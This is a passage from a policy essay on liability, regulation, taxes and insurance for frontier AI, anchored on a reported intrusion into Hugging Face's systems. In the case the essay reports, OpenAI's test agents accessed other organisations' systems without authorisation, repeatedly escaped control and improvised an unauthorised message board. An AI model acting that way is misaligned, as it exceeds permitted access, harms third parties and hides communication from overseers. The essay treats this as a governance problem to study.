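Hugging Face would have had an easier case under strict liability, since OpenAI has admitted that its models caused the intrusion. Product liability fits these facts poorly because OpenAI never sold the research model and the European directive excludes companies as claimants. A company may also prefer not to sue a firm it is working with to repair the damage. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

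California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

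International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims by the state. The first applies California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, to OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which concerns conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A court that accepted this argument would be judging the testing itself as well as the precautions, whereas courts in negligence cases seldom judge the activity itself.

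California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) refers to monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for the two named defendants would total only $400,000. The court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but the changes to OpenAI's practices may well matter more than the penalties.

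OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press reports that he also cited the company's published investigations, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Even if other laboratories share the problem, that doesn't prove OpenAI took reasonable care, but he has a point about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI alone would let its rivals continue testing as before. Other claimants have sued more widely. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack,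 according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's allegations remain unproven.

General law has so far reached further than SB 53, California's frontier AI statute. A state official told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. In the same week as Bonta's suit, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters.

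### The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes the fullest argument for a stricter standard in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts treat the training and release of the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which would make developers strictly liable for any harm that results. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer may take reasonable care and still expose strangers to a large risk. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for that harm anyway, and judges would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree.

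The Hugging Face intrusion supports only part of this argument. If the agents got out because staff ignored warnings, ordinary care would have prevented the attack and negligence would be an adequate standard. Strict liability matters more for accidents that would happen even if staff acted on every warning.

Strict liability alone does not deal with harm so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. Similarly, Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's share-offering document of November 2026, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add an amount reflecting the uninsurable risk the developer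 took.

In the earlier example, a developer has $100 billion in assets and a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The developer could not pay for $900 billion of that harm, so its expected liability is $900 million a year less than the expected harm. Suppose the weakness behind this risk also creates a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident that costs its victims $20 million. If the court added $9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $900 million a year. A safety measure that costs $300 million and halves both risks would then save the developer about $501 million in expected damages, so it would buy the measure.

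The result depends on the two accidents having the same cause. If a $5 million fix prevented the smaller accident without affecting the larger risk, the developer would buy the fix and ignore the more useful measure. Weil therefore limits the extra damages to cases where preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. A court would have to judge how close that connection was and estimate the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 0.05%, the right award would be $4.5 billion.

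American law creates further obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, a requirement that Weil would relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 450 times the compensation. Courts have sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that might have occurred, which would make the ratio much smaller. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties, so Weil's proposal probably needs a change in constitutional doctrine or a different way of collecting the money.

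### Innovation and legal certainty

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, proposes protecting developers from liability for their customers' misuse if government-authorised private bodies have certified them. Critics of broad liability worry that judges and juries in fifty states would make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, years after developers had made their decisions. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and its developer cannot predict what all of them will do.

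This uncertainty is a drawback, but it counts against negligence too. Kolstad and colleagues showed that a vague standard of care can make a firm take too little care or too much. Strict liability at least settles who pays, if the claimant can prove causation. Bonta expressed the appeal of leaving precautions to companies when he discussed ChatGPT's safety with The San Francisco Standard in 2025: "We leave it to them for the how." A developer might reasonably answer that it cannot predict which outcomes will lead to a lawsuit. The punitive damages Weil proposes would be the hardest to predict, because they depend on the probability of an event that has never happened.

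Evidence from other industries suggests that the size of liability matters more for innovation than its existence. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, greater liability was associated with more research spending and more new products. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. A plausible reason is that companies first respond to lawsuits by designing safer products, and abandon products only when liability costs become too large.

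*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits greatly increased the risk for companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. An AI developer resembles a polymer supplier in that other companies build products from its model. If a developer withdrew its model from medical companies to avoid lawsuits, its own research might continue while patients lost useful products.

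Neither study can show where frontier AI developers fall on this curve, because manufacturers in the 1980s did not sell products that could act without instructions, and no polymer supplier risked a trillion-dollar accident. But the findings weaken the claim that any increase in liability would stop innovation. They also suggest caution about punitive awards in the billions, unless a court has good evidence that the underlying risk is equally large.

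A legislature could reduce the danger to innovation by limiting strict liability to harm that frontier models cause to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Customers can compare products and negotiate terms, and they can still sue over defective products and broken promises. Strangers cannot protect themselves by choosing a product or its terms, and under negligence a careful developer can ignore their losses. Under this rule, strict liability would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, and ordinary law would have governed the bank's chatbot.

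## What kind of rule suits a technology whose safe practices are still unknown?

Disagreement about what counts as reasonable care makes negligence hard to apply to frontier AI, and legislatures face the same disagreement when they write command rules. Lawmakers can prescribe a method, prescribe a result, or require each company to work out its own precautions and follow them.

### What the regulator must be able to see

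Technology-based regulation prescribes a method, such as fitting every car with a catalytic converter. The regulator only has to check that the converter is there. But somebody must already know that the method works, and the regulated firms must be similar enough for it to suit them all.

Performance-based regulation prescribes a result, such as a maximum amount of pollution per mile, and lets firms find the cheapest way to achieve it. The regulator doesn't need to know how to build a clean engine, but it must be able to measure the pollution and tell whose car produced it.

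Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and document what it does. A food company, for example, identifies the points where germs could enter production and decides how to monitor each one. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) treats this as a distinct approach, using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. It suits industries where firms differ too much for a single method and results are hard to measure. The regulator must look inside the firm and judge the quality of its planning, which is more work than checking a device or reading a meter. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that officials have to intervene at several stages of production, and that people often disagree about what "good management" means.

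### One duty written three ways

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer keeps its copy, so it may not notice the theft. A government could use any of the three forms of rule to require developers to prevent such theft.

A method rule might require developers to encrypt stored weights and have a second employee approve any copying. An inspector could check both fairly easily. But a developer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who controlled the server running it could get around both safeguards. The research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. A rule that covered all of them would be long, and attackers would look for ways it missed. Some required methods would also prevent useful work. Keeping weights off every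 internet-connected computer would make theft much harder, but no developer could then sell access to its model online.

A result rule could forbid developers to let any unauthorised person obtain the weights. This matches the government's purpose exactly, but the regulator might never learn of a breach, and a penalty would not bring the weights back. The government could instead require each developer to withstand a simulated attack, perhaps by ten professionals with $1 million and several months to prepare. The test would expose weaknesses before a real thief found them, but it would be weaker evidence that the developer could withstand a foreign intelligence agency, which might have a hundred times as many people and a much larger budget.

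A management rule would require each developer to identify who might steal its weights, write a security plan, follow it, test it and fix any weaknesses the tests reveal. The plan could cover a bribed employee as well as a hacker, and the developer could change it as soon as a new attack appeared. However, a developer could also write a weak plan and follow it.

| Form of the duty | What the regulator must observe | Main way it fails |
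|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights; two people approve each copy | Whether the safeguards are in place | Thieves use a route that the rule does not cover |
| Let no unauthorised person obtain the weights | Whether a theft has happened | Thefts stay hidden, and penalties come too late |
| Withstand a simulated attack | Whether the attackers got in, and how realistic they were | Real attackers are stronger or use other methods |
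| Write, follow and test a security plan | Whether the plan is good and staff follow it | The plan is weak, or exists only on paper |

A government can combine these forms, for example by requiring two-person approval everywhere, ordering a simulated attack each year and leaving the rest to the developer's plan. The hard part is deciding which precautions are understood well enough to prescribe.

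### Broad principles and specific rules

Any of these duties can also be broad or specific. "Protect the weights adequately" is a principle, while "encrypt stored weights with a 256-bit key" is a specific rule. Specific rules tell developers what to do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt more easily, but they leave companies less certain of what is required and create more work for officials.

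Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that the government pays for a specific rule mostly when it writes the rule, and for a broad principle mostly each time it applies the principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed security rule costs $5 million to research and write, plus $50,000 per inspection. A broad principle costs almost nothing to write, but each inspection costs $300,000 because officials have to judge the whole case. The two approaches cost the same after 20 inspections, which a regulator inspecting six frontier developers once a year would reach in the fourth year. If security practice changed every two years, the regulator would have to replace the rule before it had paid for itself. Thousands of banks use chatbots, so a detailed rule for them would pay for itself much sooner.

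*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, with close oversight by regulators and outside experts. Governments would also quickly build up the regulators' own expertise. Some requirements could be specific from the beginning, and more would become specific as knowledge improved.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. They think developers are best placed to improve those practices but have different interests from the public. They assume that regulators lack expertise and information, yet can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also expect frontier developers to cope with legal uncertainty. They accept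 that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more specific rules.

The case for broad principles depends mostly on the assumption that regulators can assess developers' practices. This is partly plausible, because an official who reads the plans of six developers can ask why one lacks a safeguard that the other five use. But if all six plans have the same gap, comparison will not reveal it, and a regulator with little expertise may not notice. A broad principle can also distort firms' decisions about how much care to take, as a vague negligence standard can. Unlike a court, however, a regulator with enough staff to read the plans can tell a developer that its plan is inadequate before anyone is hurt.

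Someone must also tighten the rules as knowledge improves. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law each year, taking account of technical progress and international standards, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. Only the legislature can turn those recommendations into duties, so how quickly the rules tighten depends on politics as well as on knowledge.

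### When a rule loses touch with its purpose

Specific rules usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but police can enforce the limit far more consistently than an order to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws for new technologies, uses "misspecification" to mean that a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose.

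American controls on supercomputer exports show how this happens. The government wanted to stop hostile countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. As ordinary computers improved, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the government kept raising the limit:

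| Year | Limit (millions of theoretical operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| End of 2000 | 85,000 |

At first, the government could correct the rule by changing the limit. Then, in the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. After that, no limit on a single machine would have worked, because a buyer could combine machines that fell below it. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

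When a rule measures the right thing but demands too little, the government can fix it by demanding more. That only adds burden if the rule relies on a proxy that has failed. SB 53's reporting duty has both problems. Developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which may be too long, and a shorter deadline would solve that. But the duty generally covers only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and a state official said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify. Lowering the injury threshold would not help, because nobody was injured. The law uses physical harm as a proxy for losing control of a model, and California would have to replace that proxy to capture dangerous incidents that hurt nobody.

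Companies can also break the link deliberately. After the United States required licences in October 2022 to export advanced AI chips to China, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department restricted those versions a year later, in a rule that took effect within a week. Companies could similarly get around a proposed cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the cap but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot relabel it.

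*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. But reviews often become a formality, and the article acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A legislature usually takes longer to amend a statute than the Commerce Department took to restrict Nvidia's modified chips, so details that are likely to go out of date belong in regulations that an agency can change.

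### Evidence from other industries

Management-based regulation avoids many proxies by leaving the details to firms, but it works only if planning changes what firms do. The best evidence comes from pollution laws. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied 14 American states that required factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write plans but not to carry them out.

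Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants through their annual reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of chemical releases. She compared changes in releases at plants under a planning law with changes at plants elsewhere, which helps to separate the effect of the laws from national trends and lasting differences between plants. The laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, and covered plants were more likely to change their production so that they created less waste. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because plants made the cheap improvements first.

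The register itself relies on a proxy, because plants report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. A plant whose use falls just below that threshold therefore appears to have stopped releasing the chemical. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases there. Some of the measured benefit of planning may therefore come from plants no longer having to report, especially if planning pushed them below the threshold.

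Food safety offers further evidence. Since the early 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration has required juice producers to identify hazards and write plans to control them. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) estimated that the juice rule prevented roughly half of the illnesses linked to juice, or about 500 cases a year. But the rule also requires producers to cut the most dangerous germs in their juice by a factor of 100,000, so the reduction in illness can't be attributed to the planning requirement alone.

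Planning can also fail completely. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP filed a plan for responding to spills in the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife. The federal regulator approved the plan, and other oil companies filed nearly identical ones. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that few empirical studies of such approaches existed, so these cases may not be typical.

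Applying Bennear's result to AI requires care. Factories save money by wasting fewer chemicals, and planning may have shown them savings they had overlooked. A developer also has a commercial reason to protect its model weights, so a planning duty might work quite well against theft. But the developer gains much less from preventing customer misuse that harms strangers. Bennear could also measure success because factories had to report their chemical releases in pounds, while no comparable measure exists for the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe.

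### What the frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen management-based regulation. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) sets out, and the framework must explain how the developer:

- incorporates national and international standards and industry practice;
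- decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and reduces that risk;
- reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside parties to assess risks;
- protects unreleased weights from theft;
- responds to safety incidents and makes sure that staff follow the framework;
- manages the risks of its own internal use of models, including models that evade oversight.

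The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework contains. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the final law kept that approach. A developer therefore complies with the weight-security provision if it describes its security and does what it described, even if the security is poor. The legislature's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reporting mandatory, but reports are hard to standardise when each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

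Outsiders may also be unable to judge the security plan. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a complete description of a developer's defences would help thieves, but it means only an official with access to the full text can check the most sensitive part of the plan.

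The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives a detailed way to meet these broad duties. It is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework should contain:

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
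|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, if they occur in listed ways | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other risks the developer identifies |
| Danger thresholds | Developer explains how it sets them | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
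| Security of weights | Developer describes its practices | Developer names the attackers it must resist, then uses listed safeguards or equivalent ones |
| Reporting stolen weights | Only if the theft leads to death or injury | Within five days for a serious breach |
| Access to the framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year |

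The code's approach to protecting model weights falls between a method rule and a plan. A developer can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, so the list stays useful after some of its entries become obsolete. The developer still has to persuade the AI Office that the replacement works.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine the same elements as SB 53, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. Politics helps explain why these laws are similar. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and the ability to shut models down. SB 53 was the compromise that followed.

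### Should the state write the baseline?

California may now go further. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some of the ideas he had vetoed. The central proposal of the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 16 November, is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The standards would cover safety, security and transparency throughout a model's development (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). They would refer to national and international standards, and licensed private verifiers would turn them into tests (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

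None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the idea of state standards.

Without a minimum standard, a developer that promises little has an easier duty than one that promises a lot. The careful developer also takes the greater legal risk, because the state can punish it for breaking its promises, which gives developers another reason to keep their plans vague. A minimum would limit how much money a competitor could save by doing less. Wiblin also supports making companies prove that they met the standards, which would help a regulator that knows less than they do.

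Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the approach of SB 53, which lets companies design their own practices while the state collects evidence and checks their claims. They warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. Mandatory frameworks generate the evidence that later rules will need. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening outside assessment and incident reporting. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues more broadly that rules set in advance tend to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation.

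These objections apply more strongly to some baselines than others. A state standard that named particular safety tests might become obsolete before it took effect, since Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. An urgency measure could start sooner but would need two-thirds of both houses. A standard requiring developers to keep a list of every copy of their weights, or to report a theft within 48 hours, would probably still make sense in 2028. These duties do not depend on knowing which defences work best, and they would give the state information it could use to write better rules.

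Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let the evaluation continue even though the agents had improvised a message board. As a baseline, California could require developers to suspend a test whenever agents use an unauthorised communication channel, and to resume it only after someone has investigated. A rule against message boards would be a poor proxy, because the next group of agents could communicate in some other way. Developers would still choose how to detect unauthorised channels, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

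## Can taxes, subsidies and insurance make developers invest in safety?

A baseline standard requires the state to decide which precautions developers must take. If the state doesn't know which are best, it can instead use taxes, subsidies or compulsory insurance to make risk more expensive or safety cheaper, and let developers find the best precautions. This can work only if somebody can measure the risk or the safety work.

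### Taxing the risk

Corrective taxes, which Pigou proposed in 1920, charge a company for the expected harm its product causes other people. For the model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the tax would be $1 billion a year. A developer that earned $2 billion a year from the model could pay this. It would also buy the $300 million safety measure, because halving the risk would cut its tax by $500 million. The tax avoids the judgment-proof problem by collecting a manageable sum every year, whether or not a disaster happens.

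The tax works only if the amount due falls when the developer reduces the risk. The risk from some activities is hard to measure. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby rivers. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

Computing power is the easiest thing to tax in AI, since cloud providers already meter it for billing. A compute tax would discourage large training runs, including harmless ones. But the $300 million safety measure would not reduce the developer's computing bill, so a compute tax that raised the same $1 billion would give the developer no reason to buy it. The tax could also discourage safety tests, which use computing power too. American oil companies pay a similar charge, a fixed amount per barrel that goes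 into a fund for oil spills. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that funds of this kind do nothing to encourage care and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

The government could instead tax incidents, so that developers would save money by preventing them. A tax on catastrophes would have the same weakness as liability, because it would come too late and be too large to pay. Developers could afford a charge for near misses, but they discover many near misses themselves, and the charge would discourage them and others from looking carefully. At $1 million each, the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California would have cost it more than $80 million.

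A tax on evaluated risk comes closest to what Pigou had in mind. Outside testers would examine each model and its safeguards, and developers would pay less for safer models. But a test can show that a model is good at hacking without showing how likely it is to cause a disaster. If the regulator estimated that likelihood at twice its true value, the tax would be twice as high as it should be. Guerreiro and colleagues showed that even a tax based on a sound estimate can lead optimistic developers to test on too many people. A government might reasonably use test results to set a few broad tax bands, but the evidence does not support a precise charge.

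### When a limit works better than a price

Weitzman asked whether a government should set a price for an activity or fix its quantity. With complete knowledge, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters because the government must set the price or quantity before it knows what the activity will cost the firm.

Suppose that the activity is safety work. Under a quantity rule, which this section calls a limit, the government requires a fixed amount of work. Under a price, it charges the developer a set sum for each unit of work left undone, and the developer keeps working until another unit would cost more than the charge. Weitzman showed that the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately:

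*s × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)*

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of safety work, and marginal benefit is what that unit is worth to society. *C″* is the slope of marginal cost, or how quickly it rises as safety work increases. *B″* is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit helps less than the one before. The variance of the cost shock, *s*, measures how far the true marginal cost may be from the government's estimate. The result favours a price if it is positive and a limit if it is negative.

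Suppose marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 million above or below the estimate, so *s* = 4, and *C″* = 2. Under a price, the developer does one unit less safety work when it is expensive and one unit more when it is cheap. This flexibility saves an average of $1 million compared with a fixed requirement. But society loses more from the missing unit than it gains from the extra one, and the difference grows as the marginal benefit curve becomes steeper. The table gives the averages in millions of dollars.

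| Slope of marginal benefit (*B″*) | Cost saved by using a price | Benefit lost by using a price | Advantage of a price | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Price |
| −6 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Limit |

The slope is steep when harm rises sharply past a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Similarly, an AI model's safeguards might be barely strong enough to stop an amateur from getting useful help with a pathogen. Slightly weaker safeguards could let thousands of people get that help, and slightly stronger ones might add little protection. For such threats, the government should set a minimum level of protection directly. A price suits harms that grow steadily with use, such as spam, because an error in the price then does only moderate damage.

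Uncertainty about the size of the harm does not appear in the formula. It affects a price and a limit equally, unless safety work tends to be most valuable when it is also most expensive. This may well be true of AI, since the most capable models are probably the hardest to make safe and the most dangerous if they are unsafe. A price would then lead developers to do less safety work when society needs more, which strengthens the case for a limit.

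Weitzman also found that prices become more attractive when there are many firms, their costs are independent, and one firm's work can substitute for another's. A single price then shifts the work to the firms that can do it most cheaply. Frontier AI, however, has few developers, and extra safeguards on one company's model do not stop a terrorist from using another's.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when governments regulate the same harm separately, each should still choose between prices and quantities according to its own costs and benefits, provided that the uncertainties in different places are independent. That condition is doubtful for AI, because California and the European Union regulate many of the same developers.

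A limit still requires some measurement, but a pass-or-fail check may be enough. A regulator that can't measure how much safer one model is than another may still be able to tell whether a team of experts got past a model's safeguards.

### Paying for safety work

A subsidy can also correct a developer's incentives. The testing programme described earlier cost $2 million but saved the developer only $1 million, so the developer had reason to skip it. A tax credit worth 60% of the cost would reduce the developer's share to $800,000, making the tests worth running. If five other developers would have run the same tests anyway, they would claim the credit too, and the government would pay $7.2 million for one additional programme. Most of that money would be a transfer from taxpayers to companies, but raising taxes has its own economic costs.

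The case for subsidies is strongest for research that competitors can copy. Trout argues that developers spend too little on safety research because the costs come early and rivals share the benefits. For example, a reliable way to detect agents communicating through unauthorised channels would help every developer, but a tax on risk would reward the inventor only for making its own models safer. Trout cites proposals for tax incentives by the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel and by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

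It is hard to decide what counts as safety work when awarding a subsidy or tax credit. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell. Developers would therefore have an incentive to label ordinary product research as safety research. The government could reduce this problem by paying for results that outsiders have checked, such as published methods that other laboratories can use. A tax credit would also be worth little to a loss-making developer that owes no income tax, unless the government paid it in cash.

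Unlike taxes, subsidies also make an AI business more profitable, so they may encourage a company to release a product that it would otherwise have abandoned. A government that pays for safety work therefore still needs some way to stop products that remain too dangerous.

### Letting developers choose their own track

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer starts from the problem that a regulator often cannot see a company's true costs or daily behaviour, which the company can exploit. Fryer adds that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose candidates more fairly than people did, because the legal risk was too great.

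His solution is to let companies choose between two sets of rules. According to a summary on the blog aritang, a company can either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter compliance duties, or keep its information private and face strict liability, with penalties equal to the harm it causes society. The choice is meant to reveal how risky each company is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe developer causes $10 million in expected harm each year and a risky one causes $200 million. The audit track costs $5 million. An auditor has a 90% chance of finding a hidden danger, and the penalty for hiding one is $300 million.

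| Developer | Expected cost on the audit track | Expected cost on the liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $5 million | $10 million | Audit |
| Risky | $275 million | $200 million | Liability |

The sorting fails if the developers cannot pay for the harm they cause. If each could pay only a tenth of it, the safe developer would expect to pay $1 million on the liability track and the risky one $20 million. Both would choose liability, and the regulator would not learn which was safer. The liability track therefore has to require proof that a developer can pay.

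The audit track depends on an auditor who can recognise danger. If the auditor had only a 50% chance of finding the problem, the risky developer would expect to pay $155 million on the audit track and would choose it instead. Aritang also objects that some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, do not know how risky they are. A company that wrongly believes itself safe would probably choose the audit. That would be useful if the auditor discovered the mistake, but frontier AI carries risks that both the company and the auditor may miss.

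### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where the insured company takes less care because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's prevention efforts more than make up for the company's reduced care.

Insurers can influence their customers by charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover them, or leaving them to pay part of each loss. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases premiums partly on what they find. Insurers can also impose conditions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. Some insurers try to make a whole industry safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory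 airbags.

A December 2025 paper by Trout examines when such efforts would work for frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although according to the paper it did not fund the research. Trout expects little benefit from insuring small accidents, because lawsuits and the fear of losing customers already discourage them. He sees more potential in insuring against catastrophes that harm third parties, since developers competing for customers may neglect rare events and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. Insurance premiums would make developers pay now for the risk of a distant disaster.

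Insurance would do less to solve the judgment-proof problem for the largest companies. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is small compared with a leading developer's assets. Insurance could make a bigger difference to a small company with a dangerous model.

The design of a compulsory scheme matters a great deal. Trout contrasts a scheme that would achieve little with one that might work:

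| Feature | Weak scheme | Stronger scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes, which the insurer may not exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including the company's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

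Trout also favours clear and preferably strict liability. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping a customer win in court, which does nothing to prevent accidents. An insurer that covers the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge reasonable care by what other companies do.

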